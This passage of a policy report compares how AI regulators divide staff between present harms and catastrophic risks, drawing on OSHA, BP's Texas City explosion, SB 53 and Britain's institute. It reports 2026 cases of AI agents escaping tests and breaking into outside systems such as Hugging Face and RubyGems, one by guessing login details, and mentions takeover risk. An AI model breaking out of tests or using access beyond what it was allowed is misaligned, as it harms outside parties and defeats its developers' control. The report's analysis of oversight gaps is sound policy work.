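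Only the drop of 0.42 in the second experiment looks like distraction. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, three or four would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect. After they corrected for this, the drop narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The larger third experiment did not reproduce the drop, so it was probably noise, although that experiment had no British participants.

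This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people forget about present harms. It doesn't show the effect of years of such headlines, and it is much weaker evidence about regulators. A participant can rate both kinds of harm nine out of ten, but a manager who assigns a lawyer to one case for a month has to take that time from other work. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction, treating the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaving funding and regulatory attention as open questions.

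Public concern does not directly determine how regulators spend staff time. The participants considered immediate harms more likely, yet the AI Office's public enforcement has mostly concerned models. The dates legislators set, the break-ins and the skills of the AI Office's hires explain that better than public opinion does.

Concern about catastrophes could help the victims of present harms. If legislators fear rogue agents enough to pay for the 38 extra posts that the Commission wants at the AI Office, and a few of the recruits work on sexual deepfakes, efforts against both catastrophic risks and present harms will gain. But legislators could fund the posts by cutting a national authority's grant, or managers could assign every recruit to work on models. We cannot learn which would happen from a survey of newspaper readers.

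### What would change people's minds?

Someone who puts observed harms first should give more weight to catastrophic risks if models start attacking outside computers during ordinary use, without instructions to hack. They should also do so if there is evidence that resilience is failing, such as testers regularly getting orders for dangerous DNA past the companies that are supposed to screen them. It would also matter if the AI Office's own tests found serious dangers that developers missed, because that would show that inspectors can reduce these risks.

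People who put catastrophes first should worry if officials spend a year testing advanced models and learn nothing that developers or Britain's institute did not already know, because the next recruit would then probably do more good elsewhere. Evidence that open-weight models catch up within weeks should worry them too. A large audit of hiring products already on sale could also change their view if it found that the products were wrongly rejecting hundreds of thousands of people, almost none of whom had sued.

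People who think the choice is overstated need records of how officials spend their time. They have a good case if work on chatbot complaints continued at the same pace while the AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic this autumn. If the complaints sat unread until the labs had replied, the two kinds of work were competing for the same staff.

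## What happened when other regulators faced this choice?

AI enforcers have hardly any records yet of how they spend their time, but inspectors in other fields have for decades had to choose between frequent small harms and rare large ones. Some neglected disasters, and others neglected ordinary harms. Economists have explained why even honest, hardworking staff can spend their time on the wrong things.

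### Why attention moves to what managers can count

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss a dispute about paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing because the tests covered only basic skills.

In their model, an employer wants a worker to do two tasks but can measure only one of them. The worker finds both tasks equally tiring and will do some work without a bonus. On a fixed salary, the worker doesn't mind how those hours are split and follows the employer's wishes. If the employer pays a bonus for the measurable task, every hour on the other task means losing some of that bonus, so the worker moves all their time to the measurable task.

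Suppose an official on a fixed salary spends 20 hours a week on complaints and 20 looking for unreported dangers. If the value of each task is the square root of the hours spent on it, the week's total value is about 8.9. A bonus for each closed complaint then leads the official to work 50 hours, a quarter more than before, all on complaints. The week's total value falls by a fifth, to about 7.1.

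Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if the unmeasured task is essential, the best contract has no bonus, even when the employer can measure the other task well. Rewarding only the measured task does less damage if doing one task makes the other easier, for example if reading complaints helps officials spot unreported dangers. Real officials also care about their work for its own sake, so they are unlikely to abandon the unmeasured task completely.

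Biber (2009) argues in *Too Many Things to Do* that government agencies are under pressure to produce measurable results, even though few public officials earn a bonus per case. Legislators judge an agency's work partly by what they can measure, and they can cut its budget, reduce its powers or summon its head to an unpleasant hearing. Biber therefore expects agencies to underperform on goals that are hard to measure and that conflict with more measurable ones.

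This can happen even if industry has no influence over the agency and the staff want exactly what legislators want. Legislators cannot be sure that the staff share their goals, so they rely on measurements anyway. An agency could try to invent better measures, but Biber doubts that many will. Some goals are hard to measure with any technology (rare animals are difficult to find and count), and staff often have professional habits that suit the agency's main mission.

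The theory predicts that AI enforcers will neglect whatever is hard to count, not that they will always favour observed harms over catastrophes. Discrimination against applicants who never learn that software ranked them is also hard to count. An agency can put a closed complaint about a deepfake website in its annual report much more easily than a fairer hiring market or a pandemic that did not happen.

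### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City were restarting a unit that made petrol components. They overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which escaped through a drum that vented into the open air. An idling truck ignited the vapour, and the explosions killed 15 people and injured more than 170. A faulty instrument had showed that the liquid was less than nine feet deep and falling, when it was 158 feet deep.

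BP set up an independent panel under the former US secretary of state James Baker to review safety at its five American refineries. The panel (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007) distinguished between personal safety, which concerns accidents such as falls, and process safety, which means keeping dangerous substances under control. BP had mainly used injury rates to measure both. Managers took improvements in those rates as a sign that process safety was acceptable too. The panel concluded that the figures gave BP "a false sense of confidence".

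Handrails and better boots can lower a refinery's injury rate by preventing falls, but they do not fix a broken gauge or stop a tower from overflowing. Earlier releases from the same drum were more informative than the injury rate. The drum had released flammable vapour eight times before, but the refinery had investigated only three of those releases.

The panel's finding is good evidence that BP misread its own data, but weaker evidence that the misreading caused the explosion, because determining the causes was not the panel's job. That was the job of the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007), a federal body that investigates industrial accidents. The Board agreed that executives had relied too much on injury statistics, but also blamed cost-cutting, tired operators and poor maintenance. BP had ordered a 25% cut in its refineries' fixed costs in 1999 and asked for another 25% in 2004.

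BP's managers had also received clear warnings. A 2002 study found "serious concerns about the potential for a major site accident", and the refinery's 2005 business plan listed the risk that someone would be killed at the site within 12 to 18 months. Managers did too little about these warnings, so better measurements alone might not have saved anyone.

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace safety agency, had a similar problem. It concentrated on sites with high injury rates, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that this had reduced its attention to rarer but more catastrophic accidents. According to CBS News, OSHA had carried out only one process safety inspection at the refinery, in 1998. It had also visited after accidents and complaints, but those visits were usually shorter and narrower.

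OSHA's position was closer to the AI Office's than BP's was, because OSHA was a public authority choosing where to send its staff. Investigators thought full compliance with OSHA's process safety rules would probably have prevented the refinery accident. But nobody can know whether another inspection would have made BP comply, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board noted that few inspectors had the training to do one well. OSHA could not have fixed that shortage quickly by sending its ordinary inspectors to refineries.

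### Giving difficult inspections more credit

OSHA also counted every inspection equally, whether it took a day or six months. Its acting head of enforcement acknowledged in a memorandum, *Revisions to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) Weighting System* (Kapust, 2019), that this "created an unintended incentive to complete less demanding inspections". An office could raise its count by visiting many small building sites and avoiding refineries.

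In October 2015 OSHA started awarding "enforcement units" instead. A routine inspection earned one unit and a process safety inspection earned seven, according to ISHN's *OSHA to change the way it plans inspections*, a reprint of the announcement. EHS Today's *OSHA Adds to Enforcement Weighting System* reports that a quick enquiry into an informal complaint earned a ninth of a unit.

OSHA (2019) gives the formula behind the weights. Officials divided the average number of days a type of inspection took by the average for all inspections (36). They did the same with working hours (27.8 on average for all inspections), then averaged the two ratios. A type of inspection that took twice the average number of days and four times the average hours would therefore earn three units.

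A weight based on time removes the penalty for doing slow work, but it doesn't measure how much harm the work prevents. OSHA made this criticism itself when it revised its weights for fiscal year 2020. It wanted to give more credit for planned inspections of hazards that often kill workers, such as falls and collapsing trenches, even though those inspections are quick.

| Type of inspection | Units from October 2015 | Units from October 2019 |
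|---|---|---|
| Significant case, with high penalties | 8 | 7 |
| Process safety | 7 | 5 |
| Ergonomics | 5 | 2 |
| Heat | 4 | 2 |
| After a death or catastrophe | 3 | 5 |
| Planned inspection for falls or trenches | 1 | 3 |
| Other routine inspection | 1 | 1 |

Before the revision, an office needed seven trench inspections to earn as much credit as one process safety inspection; afterwards it needed fewer than two. OSHA's formula gave a planned fall or trench inspection half a unit for the time it took, and officials multiplied that by six. They multiplied the figure for the group that included chemical plants by only two, so an hour spent inspecting trenches earned about three times as much credit as an hour spent on inspections in that group.

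Falls kill many workers, so this may have been a sensible priority. But it partly restored the old incentive to do quick inspections, as the workers' rights group NELP complained in *Workplace Safety & Health Enforcement Falls to Lowest Levels in Decades* (2019). NELP also accused OSHA of making its figures look better. The inspections of fiscal 2018 counted as 38,760 units under the old weights, while the same inspections counted as 61,197 under the new ones, a rise of 58%. OSHA had warned against comparing the two totals.

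There is little evidence that the original weights worked. OSHA tested them alongside its old count for two years and concluded that the weights kept it from giving too little attention to difficult inspections, but its announcement included no figures. NELP found that heat inspections fell from 187 to 105 between fiscal 2016 and 2018, and ergonomics inspections from 69 to 23. OSHA's figures show process safety inspections falling from 238 to 137 and then recovering to 231. NELP and OSHA counted significant cases differently, but both found that the number had roughly halved. The total number of inspections hardly changed.

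So extra credit was not enough to make complex inspections more common, but these figures do not show that the weights failed. The weights already applied throughout fiscal 2016, so the figures do not compare the periods before and after OSHA introduced them. A new administration with different priorities also took office in January 2017, and the number of inspectors fell from 952 in 2016 to 870 in March 2019. Complex inspections might have fallen further without the weights.

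No independent evaluation of the weights appears to exist. According to Safety+Health's *Inspector General to OSHA*, the US Labor Department's watchdog found that OSHA lacked the outcome data it needed to judge its programmes, and that its measures mostly tracked activity. OSHA has since replaced the weights with an "Enforcement Impact Index", which is based on the resources an inspection uses, the hazards it targets and the agency's priorities. A scoring system can change which inspections staff prefer, but it can't make up for the loss of inspectors, whose number fell from 846 in February 2024 to 736 in June 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Worker Safety Agency Lost Scores of Inspectors Under Trump 2.0* (2026).

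### When complaints and public opinion decide

European data protection authorities have less control over their workload than OSHA. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, they must handle every complaint and investigate it as far as appropriate. A complainant who hears nothing for three months can take the authority to court. Nobody has a similar right to sue when an authority does not start an investigation on its own initiative.

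In 2024 the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency published *GDPR in practice*, based on interviews with 70 people from the data protection authorities of all 27 member states. Many said they had too few staff and that handling complaints left little time for their own investigations. Those investigations matter most for practices people cannot see, such as a company combining data about them.

Interviews are weaker evidence than time sheets would be, and any authority has a reason to say it needs more staff. But the account is plausible because interviewees in many countries gave it and it fits their legal duties. The AI Act puts less pressure on its enforcers, who only have to take complaints into account. Complaints can also expose large problems. The Austrian campaigner Max Schrems complained about Facebook in 2013, and the case led the EU's highest court to strike down an agreement on data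 transfers to the United States.

Public opinion can also pull an agency away from the largest risks. In 1987 the US Environmental Protection Agency published *Unfinished Business*, in which about 75 of its managers and specialists ranked 31 environmental problems by their risk of causing cancer, other illnesses, damage to nature, and losses such as damaged buildings and crops. The agency's priorities were closer to public concern than to the experts' rankings. It put a lot of effort into hazardous waste sites, which the experts mostly considered a medium or low risk, and much less into indoor radon and global warming, which they ranked higher.

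By its experts' standards, the agency gave too little attention to both radon, which was already causing lung cancer in people who could not see or smell it, and global warming, which was largely a projected risk. A preference for present harms over future ones therefore doesn't fully explain its priorities. Leaking waste near people's homes, by contrast, was visible and had frightened them, and Congress had passed laws and provided money to deal with it.

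The rankings do not prove that the agency should have moved its staff. The experts relied heavily on judgement because data were scarce. They ranked the risks that remained after existing controls, so a waste programme that worked well would have made its own problem look less important. They also left out the cost of reducing each risk, which an official needs to know before moving staff.

### When the feared disaster does not come

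Officials can also do harm by preparing for a catastrophe. In early 1976 a new strain of swine flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and killed one of them. American officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic and decided to vaccinate the whole country. No pandemic came, and officials stopped the programme in December, after about 45 million people had been vaccinated, because some of them had developed Guillain–Barré syndrome, a disorder that can cause paralysis. Later studies put the extra risk at about one case per 100,000 vaccinations, or roughly 450 cases in total.

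The programme clearly did more harm than good, but accepting a small risk from the vaccine could have been reasonable if officials had good reason to fear a pandemic that could kill many thousands of people. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the decision for the government in 1978, made the more useful criticism that officials had treated making the vaccine and giving it to people as one decision. Officials could have stored the vaccine and waited to see whether the virus spread, though more people would have died if it had spread quickly.

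At the FBI, fear of a catastrophe displaced ordinary work. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the bureau moved many agents from traditional crime to terrorism. In a 2005 audit, the US Justice Department's inspector general found that the FBI used about 2,200 fewer agents on traditional crime in 2004 than in 2000 and opened about 45% fewer criminal cases. The audit found that the shift left gaps, particularly in financial crime.

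These figures measure what the FBI gave up much better than what it gained. Nobody knows how many attacks the extra agents prevented, so the audit cannot establish that the move was a mistake. An AI authority that moved its staff from hiring software to biological weapons would have the same difficulty judging whether its move was a mistake.

### Small risks that add up

A regulator can rank every company correctly and still neglect a large problem. Regulators usually score each firm or site separately and inspect those with the highest scores. In *When Risk-Based Regulation Aims Low* (2012), Julia Black and Robert Baldwin, whose list of regulatory tasks Fry used, warned that many low-scoring sites can together do serious damage, and that a site can become more dangerous while nobody is checking it.

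Suppose one large company's hiring software unfairly rejects 5,000 applicants a year, while 2,000 small firms each use a tool that unfairly rejects ten. Inspecting the large company would achieve far more than inspecting any one of the small firms, so it belongs at the top of a ranking by firm. But together the small firms unfairly reject 20,000 people, four times as many. If they all bought their tools from a few suppliers, inspectors could deal with much of the problem by checking those suppliers. If each firm had built its own tool, inspectors would need a cheaper method than full inspections, such as random checks or published guidance.

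Ignoring low-ranked firms can still be the right decision, because the score is only an average of what inspectors expect and their time is limited. But a low score for each firm does not guarantee a low total. An authority that never visits these firms also gets no evidence that could correct their scores. This is especially dangerous with new AI products, whose first scores will rest on very little experience.

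### How AI differs from refineries

OSHA could have known what to look for at Texas City. Engineers understood how the liquid would vaporise and burn, there had been earlier releases from the same drum, and a safer design, which burns off the vapour in a flare, already existed. The process safety rules had been in force since 1992. Even the officials who feared swine flu had records of earlier pandemics. The AI Office, by contrast, has a few break-ins to study, no case of a pandemic that began with help from AI, and no established design that makes a powerful model safe.

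The AI Office would find it hard to copy OSHA's inspection weights. OSHA had records of how long thousands of inspections took, whereas the AI Office's public work on models consists mostly of requests for information, so it has little basis for calculating how much credit a full evaluation deserves. Its figures could also go out of date quickly, because companies release new models every few months and a test that suited one may miss what the next can do.

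The AI Office's starting point also differs from OSHA's. OSHA was enforcing its ordinary rules and neglecting rare disasters. Authorities cannot yet enforce the AI Act's high-risk rules at all, and most of the public steps since August 2026 have concerned models. The AI Office may not be neglecting catastrophic risks as OSHA did, so Texas City is not necessarily a reason to move even more staff to them.

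The findings about incentives probably apply to AI better than any particular indicator does, because AI authorities also have managers, budgets and annual reports. BP could start tracking leaks and overdue equipment checks as well as injuries because engineers know how a leak can lead to an explosion. Researchers don't yet know which small AI failures lead to large ones, so an AI authority could replace a misleading number with one that is just as misleading.

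## Where does the division of attention fail under the AI Act?

Even an AI authority with sensible targets and plenty of staff would miss some dangers, because the AI Act leaves them out, splits them between authorities or relies on companies to report them. Some of these gaps concern catastrophic risks and others harms that AI is already causing to people.

### A small model can be dangerous

ESM3 is a family of AI models that design proteins. A scientist enters part of a protein's sequence, shape or function, and the model fills in the rest. This could help scientists develop new medicines, but Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* that it could also help someone carry out a biological attack. They divide such an attack into seven steps and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier.

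The Act's duties on systemic risk probably don't apply to ESM3, because they cover only general-purpose models. The Commission's guidelines suggest that a general-purpose model is one that was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can generate language, or images or video from text, whereas ESM3 generates proteins. The guidelines also list models of weather and physical systems as examples that are too narrow to be general-purpose.

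Even if ESM3 counted as general-purpose, it would fall below the upper level's threshold of 10^25 operations. Qureshi and colleagues report 1.07 × 10^24 training operations for the smallest version, which anyone can download, but that number almost certainly belongs to the largest. Training usually takes about six operations per parameter for each piece of data. A model with 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion pieces of data would therefore need about 6.5 × 10^21 operations, so the downloadable version probably fails even the lower test.

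ESM3 is better evidence of a gap in the law than of an immediate danger. The ratings of the seven steps are subjective, and other researchers think today's biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real risk. ESM3's developer, EvolutionaryScale, also filtered viruses and certain toxins out of the training data for the downloadable version. But a company that trained a more capable protein model without such filtering could escape the same duties.

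The Commission could arguably close much of this gap without a new law. Its guidelines aren't binding, and the Act's criteria for designating a model mention biological sequences as a type of input and output. If the Commission decided that performing many different tasks within biology makes a model general-purpose, it could then designate ESM3 as an upper-level model. EvolutionaryScale could challenge that in court, because the Act requires "a wide range of distinct tasks" and its examples involve text, audio, images and video.

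The threshold also covers too many general models for the AI Office to examine closely. In June 2025 the research group Epoch AI counted more than 30 models above it, from 12 developers. The total must be higher now, and Kumar and Manning forecast that year that it would reach between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. If testing each model for the four compulsory risks took 240 working days, as in the earlier estimate, testing the forecast number of models once would occupy roughly 110 to 340 people for a year, while the office's safety team has 38.

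Officials can leave most of those models alone, since many will be old or close copies of others. They could also raise the threshold, but that would still leave ESM3 out. Lowering it far enough to include ESM3's largest version would add many ordinary language models. No single threshold solves both problems, so the Commission would do better to judge biological models by what they can do.

### Does the Act cover a model that escapes from a test?

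Most of the Act's duties depend on a company placing a product on the EU market or putting it into service. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before that point. Yet the 2026 break-ins happened during tests, and not only at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies. The model had guessed login details that it treated as part of the exercise.

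A company may also use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, argues that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He told Euronews it would be a stretch to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). A Commission official answered that the AI Office won't enforce the Act in the testing phase but can do so once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

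The comparison explains why officials would want to intervene, but not which article would let them. Under the Act, placing a model on the market means supplying it for distribution or use, and OpenAI did not supply its model to Hugging Face. Article 2(8) excludes testing in real-world conditions from the exemption, but the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, which does not fit an accident well.

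The Commission has a better argument about models that a company sells. It told Soares that the duties on systemic risk apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". On this view, a company that releases a model must also have managed the risks while developing it.

Lawyers look to Recital 97 to decide whether the Act covers models that stay inside the company. The law firm Weil reads it as generally excluding these models if they are not essential for providing a product or service and do not affect individuals' rights. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) also warns companies not to assume that an unreleased model is out of scope. A model that writes much of the code for a commercial chatbot might be essential to that product, and a break-in that exposes people's personal data affects their rights. But a recital only helps courts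 interpret the law and cannot create a duty by itself.

On these arguments, the answer depends heavily on what the company does with the model:

| Model that escapes | Does the Act apply? |
|---|---|
| Already on sale in the EU | Probably, since the exemption covers only testing before release |
| Still in development, but released later | Probably, though officials may have to wait for the release |
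| Never released, but essential to a product | Possibly, under Recital 97 |
| Never released and used only for research | Probably not |

The Hugging Face intrusion involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on sale in Europe, and an unreleased research model. The AI Office's safest course is probably to build its case on Sol and on the safety practices OpenAI applied to both models. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

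A court might accept that, but the AI Office's strongest remedies would still be poorly suited to the problem, because they restrict or recall models on the market and the next dangerous model may not be there yet. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company can also say it has shut down one model and moved to another. He suggests that regulators clarify what precautions they can require, possibly including limits on a model's internet access until the company has fixed the problem.

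Until a court decides, the AI Office's lawyers will have to spend time defending its authority in every such case.

### Agents with more than one supervisor

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, with little human supervision. Anthropic and Andon Labs had an agent run a small shop. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how it sold metal cubes below cost and offered steep discounts to employees who asked. A later version at the *Wall Street Journal* lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish for its vending machine.

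Suppose a shop in Brussels used a similar agent and the agent started cheating customers. If Andon Labs had built the agent on Anthropic's model, a national authority would supervise the agent and the AI Office would supervise the model. The fault might lie in the model, in Andon Labs' instructions or in a tool the shop had connected. The national authority would have the customers' complaints, while the AI Office would have Anthropic's test results.

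Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents complicate the split between the two authorities and could delay intervention. Responsibility is also spread over several companies, each of which knows things the others don't. An agent is not necessarily a high-risk system, so the company that builds it may owe few duties of its own.

Article 75 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets a national authority ask the AI Office for information about a model only when it is investigating a high-risk system and could not get the information from the developer. The office then has 30 days to supply what it considers relevant. The restriction to high-risk systems weakens the defense that every agent has a supervisor on paper and that the authorities can share what they know.

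No public case yet shows two authorities each leaving the same agent for the other to supervise. The agents in the best-known incidents of 2026 belonged to the companies that developed the models, so national authorities had no competing claim to supervise them. The problem would become more serious if small firms started selling many agents built on other companies' models.

### Harms that build up across many systems

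In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. A *decisive* risk is a sudden disaster, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. An *accumulative* risk comes from smaller harms, such as manipulation, insecure computers, lost jobs and declining trust. These could weaken institutions until a shock that society would once have survived makes it collapse.

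Enforcers are poorly placed to notice harm that accumulates across many AI systems. A national authority usually investigates one company's product, and a developer writes risk scenarios for one model. Each could do its job properly while the total harm kept growing.

Hiring offers a documented example of how this can happen, though on a far smaller scale than Kasirzadeh has in mind. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through a platform run by the software company Workday, and that every employer rejected him. In May 2025 a federal judge in California let his age discrimination claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Workday, which denies discriminating, had told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications using its software during the relevant period. That figure includes every rejection, fair or unfair, and the judge had not decided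 whether the software was biased.

Still, the case shows why checking one employer at a time can be misleading. Suppose three employers each use a tool that wrongly rejects one qualified applicant in ten. If the tools make independent mistakes, all three employers wrongly reject only about one qualified applicant in 1,000. If the employers share a tool that always makes the same mistakes, all three reject one in ten. An inspector who visited only one employer would find the same error rate in both situations, even though the shared tool causes a hundred times as many qualified applicants to be rejected by all three.

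Once the high-risk rules apply, an authority could inspect the supplier of a shared tool. It can do much less about a harm that doesn't come from a common supplier. For example, if people stop trusting genuine videos because thousands of companies and individuals have made fake ones, no single company can repair the damage.

The Act does have some wider provisions. Signatories of the Code of Practice must look for risks to society as a whole, and governments can prioritize an entire sector in their market surveillance strategies. Officials can reasonably object that Kasirzadeh's idea is too broad to help them choose which case to open, since almost any harm could contribute to a collapse. The idea would be more useful if researchers could show which harms make the others worse. Until then, an authority has better grounds for counting how many people a harm affects than for claiming that it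 brings society closer to collapse.

### Companies control much of the evidence

A developer calculates its own training compute, tells the Commission when its model reaches the threshold, and decides whether an incident is serious enough to report. Outsiders can estimate the training compute of a well-known model, but not of a model they don't know exists.

The RubyGems incident illustrates the problem with reporting. The software registry stopped accepting new users for four days from 12 May 2026, and its operator removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). OpenAI, whose agents were involved, had not filed a formal report by September.

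Soares writes that the Act required a report. Euractiv is more cautious, noting that the law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require one. OpenAI might argue that four days of disruption at a software registry did not meet the standard, or that the Act doesn't cover agents in training. Bastians and Herbosch conclude that the Hugging Face intrusion was reportable but that similar incidents in future may not be. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that, in practice, companies now decide how, when and what to report after such escapes.

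Relying on declarations can be reasonable. Tax authorities do it, and most people pay because the authorities check some returns and punish cheating. The AI Office can likewise check what companies declare and fine them for false answers. Outside researchers also uncovered the agents' activity on RubyGems and the German wiki, so a company that stays silent risks being found out.

How much that risk matters depends on the fine a company expects. Suppose a company with €20 billion in yearly turnover would gain €30 million by hiding an incident. The maximum fine is €600 million. If the company expected to pay that much, hiding the incident would stop being worthwhile once the chance of discovery passed 5%. If it expected a fine of only €20 million, it would profit from hiding the incident even if discovery were certain. The AI Office has yet to fine a model provider, so companies can only guess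 how large a fine would be.

Outside researchers are less help with discrimination and other harms that leave no public trace, so spot checks would be especially valuable there.

### Does pressure from Washington change which cases go ahead?

Officials who have good evidence may still hesitate to use it against an American company. Soares reports that Donald Trump attacked the EU over its July 2026 fine against Google and warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". This is clear evidence of pressure, but it does not show that the pressure worked, because Trump was reacting to a decision the Commission had already announced.

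An earlier Google case comes closer. Reuters reported that the Commission had planned to fine Google on 1 September 2025 over its advertising business, but delayed after the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, objected. The Commission announced a €2.95 billion fine on 5 September. If the report is right, concern about trade with the United States delayed the fine but did not prevent it.

No public evidence shows that American threats have stopped or weakened a case under the AI Act. The AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic after Trump's warning and is reportedly preparing to investigate both. A delay until January would not prove much either, because staff shortages and the dispute over testing could explain it equally well. But the pressure could have worked without leaving any record if officials avoided opening cases they expected their superiors to block.

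If threats do influence the AI Office, they will not consistently shift its attention towards either kind of harm. Many of the most capable models come from American companies, so officials might be slower to act on catastrophic risks. But they might also go easier on X over Grok's sexual deepfakes, while a small European maker of hiring software would get no help from Washington. Better evidence of influence would be a case that the AI Office's staff had recommended and senior politicians had stopped, or lighter treatment of American companies than of European ones for the same breach. Nobody can yet compare how American and European model providers are treated, because none has been fined.

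## Would separate bodies or protected budgets do better?

A single EU AI Office handles sexual deepfakes, copyright, break-ins and biological weapons, so whatever seems most urgent can take staff time from the rest. A government could prevent this by writing a separate law for catastrophic risks, setting up a separate body for them, or guaranteeing each kind of work a share of one body's staff. California, Britain and South Korea have each organised the work differently from the EU.

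### California's law for catastrophes

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, deals only with catastrophic risk. It defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of the following:

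- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- a model evading the control of its developer or user.

The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of the duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally. The reporting duty clearly covers models that a company never releases, which the EU's AI Act may not.

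Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. Only the state's attorney general can sue over a breach, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation, far less than the EU can fine a large model provider.

Other Californian laws deal with observed harms. The state enacted more than a dozen AI laws in 2025, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). Its rules now cover areas including companion chatbots, deepfakes, privacy, fraud and workers. Civil rights regulations that took effect in October 2025 would cover the hiring software. They apply the state's discrimination law to automated hiring tools and require employers to keep the data for four years, which would help a rejected applicant prove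 her case.

SB 53 failed its first major test. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state did not consider OpenAI's intrusion at Hugging Face serious enough to require a report. Under SB 53, loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. According to a California State Assembly analysis, late amendments limited some categories of incident to those that result in harm. Although legislators wrote the law to address projected risks, in most cases developers need not report anything until someone has been hurt.

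California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI anyway in November 2026, using much older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*). OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the lawsuit singles the company out over a problem every major lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

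The older laws allow a penalty of only $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the total would be $400,000. Bonta is also asking for the profits from the alleged violations and for orders to change OpenAI's practices, which would matter far more to the company.

California has separate laws for the two kinds of harm, but the same lawyers may have to enforce both. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists eight lawyers besides Attorney General Bonta. While they work on the OpenAI case, they have less time for other consumer cases.

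California may soon go further. The governor's office recommended wider incident reporting, compulsory outside testing, a power to order emergency shutdowns, and limits on AI that develops its own successors (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If adopted, these proposals would need staff. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) lists how to triage incident reports among the choices California faces in carrying out SB 53, which has already inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. Wider reporting would make the choice about triage harder.

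### Britain's institute for serious risks

Britain has a separate body, but it is not backed by legislation. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would focus on serious risks such as weapons and cyberattacks, not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute kept working on some observed harms, including fraud and child sexual abuse, so the new boundary was between security and other concerns rather than between future and present harm.

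The AI Security Institute has grown since then. It had about 90 technical staff in August 2025 and, by its own count, over 100 by March 2026. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, and £165 million for a separate programme against biological threats, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

The institute still can't order a company to do anything. Its website describes it as a research organisation within a government department, and it tests models before release in cooperation with their developers. In a September 2026 letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, the chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the AI minister what reporting requirements applied to incidents like the one at Hugging Face and whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

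*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) notes that Britain generally relies on existing regulators to oversee AI, and this is how it handles bias. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces discrimination law across the economy, has had a budget of around £17 million a year. The institute's extra £120 million is about seven times that, though it may cover several years. A separate body has clearly helped one set of risks attract money and experts, but no comparable body has taken up the harms it dropped.

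Ministers could narrow the institute's work with an announcement because no statute defines its mission. They could just as easily tell it to stop working on biological weapons. A separate body keeps a mission from having to compete with other work in the same office, but ministers can still change that mission unless a statute defines it.

### South Korea's single statute

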